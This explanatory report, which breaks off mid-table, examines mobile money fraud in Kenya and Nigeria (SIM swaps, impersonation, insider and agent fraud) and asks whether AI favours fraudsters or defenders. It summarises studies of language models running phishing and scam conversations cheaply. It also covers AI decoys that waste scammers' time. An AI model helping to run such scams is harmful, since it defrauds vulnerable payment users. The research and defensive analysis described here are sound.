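# What mobile money fraud reveals about AI offense and defense

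## How does mobile money work, and how is it defrauded?

Mobile money lets people store and transfer money through a phone account without needing a bank account. Customers deposit and withdraw cash through agents, who are shopkeepers and kiosk owners working for a commission. The phone company Safaricom launched the best-known service, M-Pesa, in Kenya in 2007. By 2025 the world had 2.3 billion registered mobile money accounts, about a quarter of them active in a given month, and more than $2.1 trillion passed through them that year, according to *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (2026) by GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators.

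As mobile money has grown, fraudsters have tricked customers, recruited company staff and hijacked phone numbers, and providers have changed their products and rules in response. This history offers evidence on whether artificial intelligence helps attackers more than defenders, and on how quickly each side adapts to the other.

Kenya's central bank let a phone company test mobile money and then expand it (Anthony, Sambuli and Sharma, 2024, *Security and Trust in Africa's Digital Financial Inclusion Landscape*). Nigeria's central bank barred phone operators from the business until late 2021, then admitted them only through subsidiaries under bank-like rules. Nigerians therefore send most of their instant payments from accounts at banks and fintech companies. This difference between the two countries determines which company can see a theft while it is happening.

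### A payment in Kenya

An M-Pesa account, or wallet, depends on a phone number, the SIM card that carries the number, and a PIN. Suppose a worker in Nairobi wants to send 1,000 shillings to her mother in a village. She gives an agent the cash, her identity card and her phone number. The agent checks the card, moves 1,000 shillings of electronic money from his own stock (his "float") into her wallet, and records the deposit in a book. She then opens the M-Pesa menu on her phone and enters her mother's number, the amount and her PIN. Safaricom lowers one balance, raises the other and texts both women. The mother withdraws the cash from a nearby agent, who should also check her identity.

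None of this requires the internet. A customer with a basic phone can reach the menu through USSD, a text session started by dialing a short code. Safaricom provides the phone service and keeps the accounts for both wallets, so it sees the sender, the recipient and the two agents.

In the year to March 2026, M-Pesa handled 46.41 billion transactions worth KES 41.68 trillion, or about KES 900 ($7) each, according to results published through the Nairobi Securities Exchange. Techweez's *Safaricom Ethiopia Cuts Losses by 96.5% as Revenue Grows 72%* (2026) gives a value of KES 23.56 trillion for the six months to September 2026, up 16.6% on a year earlier. The Central Bank of Kenya's *Mobile Payments* table lists 621,389 active agents across all providers in March 2026.

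### A payment in Nigeria

A Nigerian customer usually holds an account at a bank, a microfinance bank or a fintech company such as OPay or PalmPay. The account is linked to a state-issued National Identification Number (NIN) or to a Bank Verification Number (BVN), which ties a person's accounts at different banks to one set of fingerprints and one photograph. To pay someone at another institution, the customer enters the recipient's account number, the amount and a PIN. The instruction goes through the Nigeria Inter-Bank Settlement System (NIBSS), which the Central Bank of Nigeria (CBN) and the country's commercial banks own jointly. The recipient's institution credits the account within seconds.

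The institutions have traditionally settled between themselves later. Under NIBSS Instant Payments (NIP), the main system for such transfers, they total what they owe one another and pay only the difference, according to the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. If one bank's customers send ₦500 million to another's customers and receive ₦450 million from them, the first bank pays ₦50 million. The delay doesn't protect fraud victims, because the recipient can spend the money long before the banks settle.

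NIP carried nearly 11 billion transfers in 2024, according to CBN figures in Financial Afrik's *Fintech* (2026). They were worth ₦1.07 quadrillion, then about $703 billion (Akintaro, 2025, *E-payment transactions in Nigeria hit all-time high*), so the average transfer was around $64, nine times the M-Pesa average. NIBSS has begun to replace NIP with the National Payment Stack, which also settles payments between institutions immediately. By the end of November 2026, the new system had carried 258 million transactions worth ₦13 trillion (Ekeghe, 2026, *Nibss National Payment Stack Processes N13trn in 258m Transactions*), about as many transactions as NIP carried every nine days in 2024.

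### Fast payments, phone numbers and small sums

Stolen mobile money is hard to recover, first because payments are so fast. Wambugu (2024) notes in *Mobile money fraud typologies and mitigation strategies*, a study for GSMA, that a mobile money payment is usually complete as soon as the customer confirms it, whereas many bank transactions still go through a clearing stage. A provider can return stolen money only while it is in an account that someone can freeze. Once someone has withdrawn it as cash, the provider can't recover it by changing the ledger.

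Honest mistakes are hard to undo for the same reason, and they are common. ThisDay's *New Data by SIIPS* (2026) reports that over half of 1,403 digital payment users surveyed in 15 African markets had experienced problems such as delays or paying the wrong person. Fraudsters also fake these mistakes, as in a scam Anthony and colleagues describe, where the customer receives a fake text announcing a deposit, then a call from someone who says the money was sent by mistake and asks for it back.

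The phone number causes a separate problem because it also serves as an identity. People send money to it, providers send confirmations to it, and banks call it to check that a customer really ordered a payment. Anyone who takes over the number can therefore pass as its owner. Wambugu describes a bank that calls customers to confirm some transfers. A fraudster who has moved a customer's number to his own SIM card, a technique called a SIM swap, can answer the call and confirm the transfers himself. Operators also issue numbers in sequence, so valid phone numbers are much easier to guess than bank account numbers. In Nigeria, NIBSS plans to reduce the reliance on phone numbers with a code that lets people pay and receive money without giving out a phone or account number.

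Most people in Africa who use mobile money do so on basic phones, through USSD, according to the payments writer Light. Safaricom's network had 33.16 million smartphones among 71.56 million customers in the year to March 2026 (HapaKenya, *Safaricom hits historic Ksh 118.4B net profit as Kenya core business surges*, 2026), though the count includes Ethiopia and customers who do not use M-Pesa. In Nigeria, USSD accounted for only about 1.4% of electronic transactions in 2025, but its use rose by a fifth that year while the number of mobile app transactions fell, according to CBN figures in Adegbesan's *ATM transactions rise 208% to N89trn* (2026). A defense that needs an app, a camera or a fingerprint reader leaves out customers with basic phones.

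The sums are also small. A provider cannot afford to have an analyst phone the sender of a seven-dollar payment, so it has to rely on cheap automatic checks for almost every transaction. Wambugu notes that the police may see a theft as trivial even when it ruins a poor household, and few victims pursue a case to its end.

### One theft, step by step

Wambugu's examples can be joined into a typical theft, with five steps from the first contact to the cash.

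**Reaching the victim.** A fraudster calls a mobile money customer and poses as customer support. He may have picked the number at random or bought the customer's details from an agent who sold entries from his transaction book. If he bought the details, the agent could have stopped him by keeping the book private. The phone operator can also stop him by blocking numbers that customers have reported.

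**Obtaining credentials or consent.** The caller says he needs to fix a technical fault, and the customer gives him her PIN and identity number. He uses these details to persuade the operator to move her number to his SIM card. The customer can stop the fraud by hanging up, and the operator can stop it by refusing the swap. One provider refuses automatically if the customer has dialed a code to lock the SIM. After that, the number can be moved only at the provider's shop, with identity documents. Wambugu recounts an attempt that failed at this step because the victim had set the lock months before.

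The fraudster now controls the customer's phone number and has the PIN, so he can pass as the customer and request a transfer. The provider can still notice that the SIM is new, the amount unusual or the recipient unfamiliar, and hold the payment. Many providers use fixed rules for this. Others use a fraud-scoring model, a statistical or machine-learning program that estimates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent. Either way, the provider has to decide within seconds.

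**Mule accounts.** The money goes to a mule account, which is used to receive stolen funds and pass them on. Fraudsters open these accounts with stolen or forged identities, or use the accounts of willing helpers. The institution that holds the mule account can stop the theft by checking identities properly at registration or by freezing the money when it arrives. In Kenya that institution is often Safaricom again. In Nigeria it is often a different company from the victim's bank, so the two have to contact each other before the money moves on.

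In the cash-out, someone withdraws the stolen money, usually at several agents, or turns it into another form that nobody can take back. The agent is the last person who can stop the theft, by insisting on identification. But agents earn commission on withdrawals, so they lose money when they turn a customer away. In one of Wambugu's examples, the fraudster says he has forgotten his identity card, and the agent pays him anyway.

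Many providers learn of a theft only after this last step. In Wambugu's survey, 96% of the industry professionals said they detect fraud through customer complaints, and 55% said they detect it through automated systems.

### The types of fraud

Wambugu divides mobile money fraud into four main categories: impersonation, insider fraud, agent fraud and cyber fraud (hacking and malicious software). Most frauds against customers fall under impersonation, and it helps to divide these by who makes the payment.

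In account takeover, a criminal uses the victim's account without permission. The theft above is one example. In another, an agent watches a customer type her PIN and later uses it to get into her account.

In authorized push payment (APP) fraud, a fraudster deceives the victim into making the payment herself. Wambugu does not use the term, but one of her examples fits it. The customer receives a text message saying that she has won a prize in the provider's promotion and must pay a processing fee to collect it.

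The same lure can be used for either fraud. In a version that Anthony and colleagues describe, the "winner" has to enter her PIN to claim the prize, and the fraudster then uses the PIN to get into her account. Both frauds rely on social engineering, which means deceiving a person into giving up credentials or sending money, but they call for different defenses. A PIN, a SIM lock or a fingerprint checks that the rightful customer is operating the account, but in APP fraud the customer makes the payment herself. The provider therefore has to judge whether the payment makes sense, or give her a reason to doubt the recipient, for example by showing the account holder's name before she confirms.

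Some cases are hard to classify. Wambugu describes a caller who poses as provider staff and talks a customer through entering "codes" that supposedly update her details but actually transfer money. She makes the payment herself without knowing it.

In insider fraud, staff at a bank, fintech company or phone operator commit the fraud or help someone else commit it. In one of Wambugu's examples, employees empty long-unused mobile money wallets, because the owners are unlikely to complain. They send the money to accounts registered under false names, then withdraw it.

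Agents can defraud the customer or the provider. For example, an agent might take 5,000 in cash from a customer, credit only 4,500, and promise the rest later. An agent might also split one $250 deposit into two of $125 to earn $3 in commission from the provider instead of $2. In that case the customer loses nothing and may never find out.

It is harder to establish which of these types matters most. Wambugu surveyed professionals in 34 countries, including Kenya and Nigeria, and asked which schemes were most prevalent. Of the respondents, 90% named identity fraud, 88% social engineering, 87% insider fraud and 79% SIM swaps. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only about fifty people, half of them from mobile money providers. They measure how many practitioners consider each scheme common, not how much money each one takes.

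The survey's loss estimate needs similar care. Respondents put the average loss at $1.06 million a year per provider, which Wambugu calculates as 0.03% of the value an average provider handles, or about three cents per hundred dollars. This share, the money lost to fraud divided by the total value of payments, is the loss rate. Because the calculation divides an estimate from a small survey by a worldwide average, it gives an order of magnitude at best.

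The categories also overlap. In the same survey, 94% of respondents said the fraud they encountered most often involved both insiders and outsiders, and 88% named collusion with outside fraudsters as a main form of insider fraud. A SIM swap that looks like an outsider deceiving the phone company may have begun with an employee who supplied the customer's details or approved the swap.

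## What would it mean for AI to favor attackers or defenders?

Fraudsters and payment providers both spend money to outdo each other, and both can buy AI. Researchers compare the two sides using the offense-defense balance, which is how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. Scholars of international relations developed the idea to explain when countries go to war, and others have since applied it to cyberattacks and AI.

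### When both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines how the balance changes as both sides' budgets grow. It defines F(A, D) as the success that an attacker who invests A can expect against a defender who invests D. One measure of the balance is D divided by the smallest A that achieves a chosen level of success. If the defender has spent $1 million and the attacker needs $3 million to reach that level, the ratio is one third. A higher ratio means an easier attack. The other measure is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio between the two budgets. Either measure can change as the budgets grow, even if they grow at the same rate.

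Their software example shows why. Suppose an attacker and a defender search separately for ten undiscovered flaws in a program, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If the attacker puts in A units and the defender D, the attacker has A × (10 − D)/10 usable flaws on average. That is 0.9 flaws at one unit each, 2.5 at five, 0.9 again at nine, and zero at ten. When both sides put in little effort, they rarely find the same flaws, so equal increases help the attacker. Past five units each, further increases help the defender because it finds and repairs most of the flaws.

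In this model, a better tool for finding flaws has the same effect as a bigger budget for both sides. AI therefore helps attackers until defenders can find most of their own flaws, and then it helps defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe still call the short-run effect ambiguous. If both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which favors the defender.

Their result holds only if the number of weak points is limited and the defender wins wherever both sides have covered the same one. SIM swap fraud fits these conditions, because a phone operator's swap procedure has a limited number of loopholes that the operator can close. Social engineering fits less well, because a customer who has learned to distrust fake prizes may still believe a caller who claims to be from customer support, and new customers register every day. However, nearly all of the stories a fraudster can invent have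 to end in a payment that the provider processes, so a provider that could judge payments accurately would not need to teach every customer to recognize every trick.

The model also has a single round of investment, so it leaves out how long a defense lasts before attackers get around it.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyberattackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and considers how AI would affect each. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University whose work the UK government funded, concluded that there is no single answer to which side AI favors, partly because attacks have such different aims, from money to military coercion, and partly because AI strengthens some arguments on each side. In payment fraud the aims don't vary in this way, since both sides are fighting over money. But AI still strengthens arguments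 on each side, which has led to three positions.

### The case that AI favors attackers

A phone scammer can hold only one conversation at a time, and each takes effort whether or not the person pays. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, argued that a language model would let one scammer run hundreds or thousands of cons at once, in any language. They also expected a subtle, flexible chatbot to find far more victims than the old emails about royal fortunes (a passage highlighted by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, 2023).

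AI could also bring in new fraudsters. Lohn expects it to make it easier for aspiring attackers to get started, and Michael Jabbara, a risk executive at the card network Visa, told reporters that this has already happened with fraud, according to the news site allAfrica. Visa sells fraud protection to banks, so it benefits when they worry about AI.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) tested phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a link or giving up information, on human subjects. The fully automated emails cost about four cents each for the AI and one cent for new sending addresses, and they were estimated to earn more per hour than any method that used human labor. The researchers probably overstated the profits, because they assumed that each success was worth $136 and left out the time needed to turn a click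 into money.

Cheaper preparation also gives attackers more potential targets. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) explains that an attack with a large upfront cost needs many victims to pay for itself, so attackers have mostly left small groups alone. When preparation gets cheaper, a scam written in a language with few speakers becomes worth running.

Fraudsters can also adopt tools faster than providers. Lohn lists bureaucracy and the need for reliability among the defender's disadvantages. A fraudster can try a new model on the day of its release and tolerate its mistakes, but a provider that blocks honest payments loses customers.

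### The case that AI favors defenders

While a fraudster sees one side of a few conversations, a provider holds years of customer records, including which payments turned out to be fraudulent, and can examine every new transfer before the money moves. Lohn lists the ability to observe one's own network among the defender's advantages. Defenders can also give their AI as much data and computing power as they choose, while an intruder has to stay hidden. AI could investigate far more alerts than human staff can, so a provider could flag payments more readily.

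Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, argues that adding defenses can also offset an increase in attacks. If each layer of defense fails 43% of the time, independently of the others, an attack gets through ten layers about twice in 10,000 tries. Each extra layer lets the defender face 2.3 times as many attacks at the same overall risk, so about 16 more layers would make up for a millionfold increase. Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. If a layer stays broken once beaten, the number of attempts needed grows only in proportion to the number of layers, and the defender then has to detect the attempts and repair the damage.

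The assumption that security checks fail independently is weak for payments. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a PIN, a SIM lock and a fingerprint check all fail together because the rightful customer makes the payment.

Visa's figures show a similar pattern. allAfrica reports that fraud involving device tokens, which stand in for card numbers on a particular phone or computer, was 9.6% lower in the second half of 2025 than a year earlier. Visa's chief risk officer, Paul Fabara, said payments at the network level "continue to get safer," though Visa has a commercial interest in that claim. In the same six months, Visa linked nearly $1 billion to scams, more than to any other type of consumer payment fraud. Some of the improvement may therefore be displacement, in which protecting one channel, institution or type of victim moves fraud to another.

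### The case that institutions decide

Neither argument helps a defender who doesn't act. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) point out that theories of how the offense-defense balance scales assume that defenders respond to the threat. What they call "trailing-edge organizations" run old software, understaff their security teams and install updates late. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication. Many trailing-edge organizations have escaped harm because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. Easier attacks would remove that protection before these organizations had improved their defenses.

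They use the American credit bureau Equifax as an example. An internal audit had told the company to install software patches automatically and keep a proper inventory of its systems. Equifax had not followed this advice by 2017, when staff fixing a serious flaw missed one old application. Attackers entered through that application and took the records of about 148 million Americans. Equifax already knew what was wrong, so a better tool for finding weaknesses would have made little difference.

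In Nigerian payments, the nearest equivalent is a small microfinance bank that can receive instant transfers from the country's largest banks. If it checks identities poorly, a fraudster can open mule accounts there to receive stolen money, whichever bank the victim uses. The large bank may have excellent AI, but by then the money is at a bank without it.

Some defenders may also decide that stopping fraud isn't worth the expense. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who responds. Investing enough to deter the attacker entirely can cost the defender more than the losses it would prevent. Wambugu roughly estimates that providers lose three cents per hundred dollars, so this is a practical concern, particularly where customers bear the losses.

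A provider's spending on defense can also give fraudsters a reason to spend more on AI. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models attackers who use AI to wear down a defense. In this model, attackers gain more from AI when there is more defense to wear down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that defensive AI can shift the balance between attackers and defenders in ways that are sometimes hard to predict.

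Murphy works at Harvard Law School and Stone works independently, so they have a less obvious commercial interest in their conclusion than Visa has in its claims. But their evidence comes from corporate computer systems, and payment providers differ because they face fraud every day and have had little chance to rely on attackers ignoring them.

### What makes a scam profitable

A simple formula shows where AI could help each side. A fraudster's profit is

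**N × (p × v × k − c)**

where N is the number of people contacted, p the chance that a contact pays, v the amount the victim sends, k the share of the money that the fraudster cashes out before someone freezes it, and c the cost of each contact. The cost includes wages, phone calls, SIM cards and stolen customer data.

In a hypothetical scam, with numbers not taken from fraud records, two in every thousand people contacted pay (p = 0.2%), each victim sends ₦44,000, the fraudster cashes out 70% of it, and each contact costs ₦50. The table shows what happens when contacts become cheaper, when a provider limits payments to ₦20,000 (a figure Nigerian rules use for some transfers), and when both happen.

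| Case | c | v | Takings per contact (p × v × k) | Profit per contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | ₦50 | ₦44,000 | ₦61.60 | ₦11.60 |
| Contacts cost half as much | ₦25 | ₦44,000 | ₦61.60 | ₦36.60 |
| Payments capped | ₦50 | ₦20,000 | ₦28.00 | −₦22.00 |
| Both | ₦25 | ₦20,000 | ₦28.00 | ₦3.00 |

Halving the cost of a contact roughly triples the profit per contact, from about ₦12 to ₦37. The cap turns the scam into a loss, but cheaper contacts bring it back to a profit of ₦3. A person making calls could probably earn more doing other work, but a fraudster whose software could make a million contacts would still earn about ₦3 million. N therefore matters as well as c, because AI lets a fraudster repeat a small profit many more times.

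Freezing stolen money faster can also make the scam unprofitable. At a cost of ₦50 per contact, the scam loses money once k falls below about 57%. At ₦25, k has to fall below about 28%, so the provider has to freeze a much larger share of the money.

The model leaves out fixed costs and the risk of arrest, and it assumes the variables are independent when they often aren't. For example, a longer, more patient conversation raises c and may also raise p. The model is still useful because it shows that a fraudster with cheaper labor can lose to a defender who changes another variable.

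### Why Nigerian scammers mention Nigeria

*Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses a similar calculation to explain why scammers name a country that many readers recognize as a sign of a scam. In an online catalog of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money, and another 34% named other West African countries. People who invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes could just as easily claim to be in Switzerland.

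Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that an obviously false story saves scammers work. An email costs almost nothing to send, but every reply begins a long exchange. Someone who replies but then grows suspicious and drops out wastes the scammer's time. An absurd story puts off doubters before they reply, leaving a small group who are more likely to pay.

In Herley's model, d is the share of people who would pay, G is the net gain from each of them, and C is the cost of a failed attempt. Contacting everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C/(G + C). If one person in a hundred would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. When d is below the threshold, the scammer has to choose targets carefully, and mistakes become very expensive. In one of his calculations, a tenfold fall in d cuts the number of victims found by a factor of 1,000. The scammer also needs many past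 victims to learn what a likely victim looks like, and these are hardest to find when victims are rare.

Cheap automated conversation weakens the argument because talking to doubters no longer costs much. Suppose an absurd email draws ten replies and two payments, while a believable one draws 100 replies and four payments. Each payment brings the fraudster ₦30,800 after freezes, as in the starting example. If a conversation costs ₦1,000 in human labor, the absurd email earns ₦51,600 and the believable one ₦23,200. If a conversation costs ₦25, the absurd email earns ₦61,350 and the believable one ₦120,700. The fraudster now earns more by fooling more people at first, even though most of them drop out. Cheap conversations would also give the fraudster more data on who pays.

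AI can already hold scam conversations cheaply. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) had ten AI models play the seller in a scam that offers free furniture and asks for a delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers, and the 1,200 conversations cost at most $18, or 1.5 cents each. The buyer paid in 61% of them, but this is weak evidence of how often real people would pay, because the buyers were simulated and Squire had instructed them to want the furniture. The cost is better evidence, though it leaves out creating marketplace accounts and receiving real money. One model, Grok, refused to take part in any conversation, so a fraudster's choice of model matters. Squire works for F-Secure, a company that sells protection against online scams.

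Even if talking to victims cost nothing, a fraudster would still need somewhere to send the money. In a later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that stolen bank passwords are plentiful but mules are scarce, because each mule can be used only once or twice before banks begin reversing the transfers. Mobile money payments are harder to reverse, but providers can still close mule accounts. As talking to victims gets cheaper, the supply of these accounts may become the main limit on how many people a fraudster can rob.

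Defenders can exploit this with decoys. Herley suggested flooding scammers with plausible targets who would never pay, so that real victims became harder to find. In the naira example, if decoys made up half the contacts, p would fall to 0.1% and the scam would lose about ₦19 per contact. If AI halved the cost per contact, the scam would still make about ₦6 per contact, so decoys work less well against scammers who use AI to run the conversations.

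Decoys can also uncover mule accounts. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models an AI scammer that must judge from each reply whether it is talking to a victim or an AI decoy. It reveals its payment details only when it is confident enough that it has found a victim. If it reveals them to a decoy, the defender can report the mule account, which the scammer then has to replace. In the paper's simulations, scamming loses money once decoys are common enough. If both sides improve at the same pace, better acting by the decoys outweighs better detection by the scammer. These results depend on the starting values chosen for the simulations. Siadati is also affiliated with the company Cybera Global.

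### Four predictions

Fraud records can test these positions. In a Lawfare article, Jason Healey and Tarang Jain sort evidence of whether attackers or defenders are winning online into threat, vulnerability and consequence. For payments, the number of attempted frauds measures threat, the share that succeed measures vulnerability, and the loss rate measures consequence. Schneier notes in *Measuring the Attack/Defense Balance* that Healey considers trends more important than particular figures. The length of the adaptation cycle, from one side's new method to the other side's working answer, also measures how fast each side responds.

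As both sides adopt AI, loss rates should rise if it favors attackers and fall if it favors defenders. In the second case, the total stolen could still grow because people make more payments. If institutions decide the outcome, loss rates should diverge among providers with access to similar AI, depending on how quickly they adopt it and whether they act on its warnings.

A rise in fraud attempts can't show which side AI favors. All three positions allow for a rise, because cheaper contacts make more scams worth trying. Cheaper contacts should also draw fraudsters toward smaller sums and poorer customers, since a lower c makes a lower v profitable. Where defenders have made fraud unprofitable, attempts should eventually fall.

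**The share of attempts that succeed** should rise if AI makes fraudsters more persuasive or better at avoiding checks, and fall if it makes defenses stronger. But it can also fall because AI makes it easier for fraudsters to contact unlikely victims. If attempts triple while the success rate halves, losses still rise by 50%, assuming the average theft stays the same. A falling success rate therefore favors defenders only if it outweighs the rise in attempts.

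AI's effect should show in how quickly fraudsters and providers adapt to each other. If AI favors attackers, fraudsters should get around new defenses sooner, while providers take as long as before to respond to new frauds. If it favors defenders, providers' response times should shorten by more than fraudsters' do. If institutions are the main constraint, AI may detect a new fraud within hours, but the provider will still have to wait for a budget, a rule or another company's cooperation before it can respond.

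## How has the contest between fraudsters and M-Pesa run?

Safaricom has answered each of the main frauds against M-Pesa, sometimes only after many years. Kenyan sources date most of the later frauds and countermeasures fairly well, but it is much harder to establish whether customers now lose a larger or smaller share of the money they send.

### Agents and fake messages

M-Pesa's first customers had to trust an agent with their cash and a text message as their receipt, and fraudsters abused both. A Visa review of digital finance in developing countries describes criminals who posed as M-Pesa agents to get users' personal information. Fraudsters also sent fake deposit texts, which worked on people who read the message without checking their balance.

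Exact dates for the early frauds are scarce. An undated article in Business Today reports that Safaricom dismissed staff for theft, fraudulent SIM swaps and breaking the rules on start keys, the codes that activate an M-Pesa account. In the year the article covers, the company investigated 33 employees, two more than the year before, and reported three cases to the police.

According to Visa, Safaricom responded to the frauds with stronger user authentication, warnings to customers and restrictions on agents. In the year to March 2024, for example, Safaricom locked each agent's till, the account an agent uses to serve customers, to an authorized location, outside which it stops working. A criminal with a movable till could presumably cash out stolen money anywhere, so the police would have no shop to visit.

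Safaricom (2024) reported that the lock curbed fraud but also reduced the number of active agents. Honest agents who wanted to move needed the company's help, and Safaricom handled 14,316 till relocations that year.

Some agents cheat Safaricom itself to earn extra commission. In the year to March 2025 the company uncovered KES 1.7 billion in inflated agent deposits, according to People Daily's *Safaricom fires 113 staff amid strengthened governance and ethics measures*. A year later it recovered KES 953 million linked to inflated commissions, according to Wakoba (2026), *Safaricom Dismissed 118 Employees in Fraud Cases*. The KES 1.7 billion is the value of the deposits, and Safaricom would have lost only the commission it paid on them. Neither sum should be counted in customers' losses.

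### Callers with a real phone number

Until recently, everyone who received an M-Pesa payment also received the sender's phone number. Fuel stations, grocers and motorcycle taxi drivers could save their customers' numbers, share them or sell them. TechCabal's *How M-Pesa's new number masking feature could stop thousands of scams* describes one group that used such numbers. In 2025 Kenya's Directorate of Criminal Investigations arrested six people in Mombasa who had called customers while posing as bank and phone company staff, and had persuaded them to give up PINs and passwords. The group had spent more than KES 500,000 ($3,875) on software that disguised the origin of its calls. That is a large fixed cost for a phone scam, so the callers must have expected to spread it over many victims.

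Safaricom first tried to make customers more suspicious. One of its campaigns used the slogan "Jiulize ni ukweli ama ni con," which means "Ask yourself whether it's true or a con."

Hiding phone numbers protects customers without any effort on their part. In 2024 Safaricom announced that it aimed to share fewer full names and phone numbers in payment confirmations, and the Central Bank of Kenya later approved the change. In transfers between individuals, the recipient now sees only part of the sender's number and has to ask for the rest, and the sender can refuse. TechCabal reports that the system also hides a payer's full name and number from merchants. Wakoba reports that Safaricom had completed the change for transfers between individuals by the time of its 2026 sustainability report. By then, recipients had been able to collect numbers for well over 15 years.

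Masking removes only one source of phone numbers, since fraudsters can still dial at random or buy numbers from dishonest agents. But a random caller doesn't know that the person who answers has just paid for fuel at a particular station, and details like that make a false story believable.

Fraudsters also have methods that don't need a phone number. According to Wakoba's account of the company's report, social engineering was the leading fraud threat to M-Pesa customers in the year to March 2026, and the largest part of it took place in person. This would include, for example, a stranger offering to help a customer with her phone. Some fraudsters may have switched from phone scams, but masking is too recent to explain much of the in-person fraud. This matters for the debate about AI because a chatbot can replace a scammer on the phone but not one who meets the victim in person.

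### SIM swaps and the bank's missing information

A Kenyan phone number is often a username for mobile banking as well as a mobile money account, so a SIM swap can expose both. The fraudster also receives the one-time passwords that banks send by text. TechCabal reports that fraudsters deceive or bribe the phone company's agents into making the swap.

Safaricom's own investigations provide the longest data series on this fraud. Its *2023 Sustainable Business Report* (2023) lists six SIM-swap cases in the year to March 2020, then four, ten and fourteen in the next three years. By the year to March 2022, SIM swaps were the most common type of case the company investigated, according to *Safaricom fires 24 employees for M-Pesa fraud* (Ngugi, 2022). Safaricom had by then set up teams to work on fraud analytics, customer awareness and internal processes. Its *2021 Sustainable Business Report*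 (2021) lists irregular SIM registrations among the teams' first targets.

SIM swaps were a particular problem for banks, which sent one-time passwords to customers' numbers without knowing, as Safaricom did, when a number had moved to a new SIM. In March 2023 Safaricom announced SIM-Swap-Check, which lets banks check when a customer's SIM last changed. Capital Business' *Six Banks take up Safaricom's Sim swap anti-fraud solution* explains that the bank then judges how likely the transaction is to be fraudulent and whether to take further steps. For example, the bank can hold a transfer of savings and ask for more proof if the customer's SIM changed an hour earlier, or let the transfer through if the SIM is three years old.

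The service needs no AI. It works because the victim's phone loses its connection as soon as the swap goes through, so a fraudster who waits until the swap no longer looks recent risks discovery. But the check protects a customer only if her bank uses it, and Safaricom had signed up six banks when it announced the service. It gave each bank a number of free checks per month and charged for more, so a bank that wanted to check every small transfer would have to pay. A recent swap is also only grounds for suspicion, not proof of fraud, because people who replace a lost phone have a new SIM too.

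Safaricom offered the banks a second service, ATM Vicinity Check, at no cost. It allows a cash withdrawal only if the customer is in the same place as the ATM.

Safaricom has since tightened the SIM swap itself. Mwanaspoti's *How Kenyans lost Sh491m, cryptos via SIM hijack* describes Single View, a platform that runs 18 automatic checks before a swap, including whether the phone is roaming and whether the request comes from an area known for fraud. The system makes the decision, so a fraudster gains much less by deceiving or bribing the person at the counter. Safaricom reported that this reduced fraudulent swaps by 65%. The figure is the company's own estimate, but an effect of that size is plausible because every swap goes through the same procedure.

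### One percentage, two meanings

Interpol's account of the same fraud is much more alarming. According to Mwanaspoti, Interpol reported that SIM-swap fraud in Kenya rose 327% in 2025, and that fraudsters obtained more than 123,000 fraudulent SIMs and took about $3.8 million (KES 491.6 million) from mobile wallets.

The 327% figure almost certainly comes from Safaricom's case count. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2025) reports that the company's SIM-swap investigations rose from 11 to 47 in a year, a 327% increase. These investigations appear in the same anti-corruption record as Safaricom's dismissals, so they mainly concern staff who may have helped with swaps. The count doesn't measure how many customers lost their numbers, and it can rise because the company looks harder for dishonest staff, even if fraud stays the same.

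The 123,000 SIMs are hard to reconcile with Safaricom's 2024 report that it had cut malicious swaps to 40 in every 750,000 transactions, or one in 18,750. If "transactions" means SIM swaps, 123,000 fraudulent ones at that rate would imply 2.3 billion swaps in total, or about 40 for each of Safaricom's 57.93 million Kenyan customers. The two figures cover different years, and Interpol's covers the whole country, but they still can't both describe the same thing. Interpol may have included SIMs that criminals registered under stolen identities without taking over anyone's number.

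### Staff who help

Safaricom dismissed 118 employees in connection with fraud in the year to March 2026, up from 113 the year before, and referred 14 cases to the police, up from seven. TechCabal's *Safaricom fires 113 employees over fraud as internal cases rise* (2025) gives 95 dismissals for the year to March 2024. It labels the 95 and the 113 as figures for 2023 and 2024, but Safaricom's financial year ends in March, so the 113 dismissals belong to the year to March 2025.

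The recent numbers are four to five times Ngugi's figure of 24 dismissals in the year to March 2022, but most of this apparent increase in corruption comes from a change in counting. In the year to March 2024, Safaricom included its franchise operations for the first time and widened its reviews to areas such as Lipa na M-Pesa, its service for paying merchants. The figures since then are more comparable. They rose by 19% in the first year and by 4% in the second, when M-Pesa's active customers grew by 16%.

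The rise in SIM-swap investigations from 11 to 47 is harder to dismiss, because both figures come after the change. Over the same period, investigations of unauthorized access fell from 92 to 57. Dishonest staff may have switched to SIM swaps, or investigators may have shifted their attention to them. Safaricom has also gone to court in two cases over staff misconduct and leaked customer data.

Kenya's banks have the same problem. Radio Generation's *KCB tightens grip on fraud as 60 employees lose jobs* reports that Equity Group dismissed about 2,000 people after a review of questionable dealings between staff and customers. Investigators looked for staff who had received money from customers and colleagues in their salary accounts or mobile money wallets. The dismissals covered many kinds of ethics violations, so not all of those dismissed were necessarily fraudsters.

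### What the loss figures measure

Kenya has several counts of fraud, and newspapers often quote them together. The table lists the main ones.

| Measure | Who counted | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank losses to fraud, all channels | Banks, for the Central Bank | KES 412.5 million (2023) | KES 1.59 billion (2024) |
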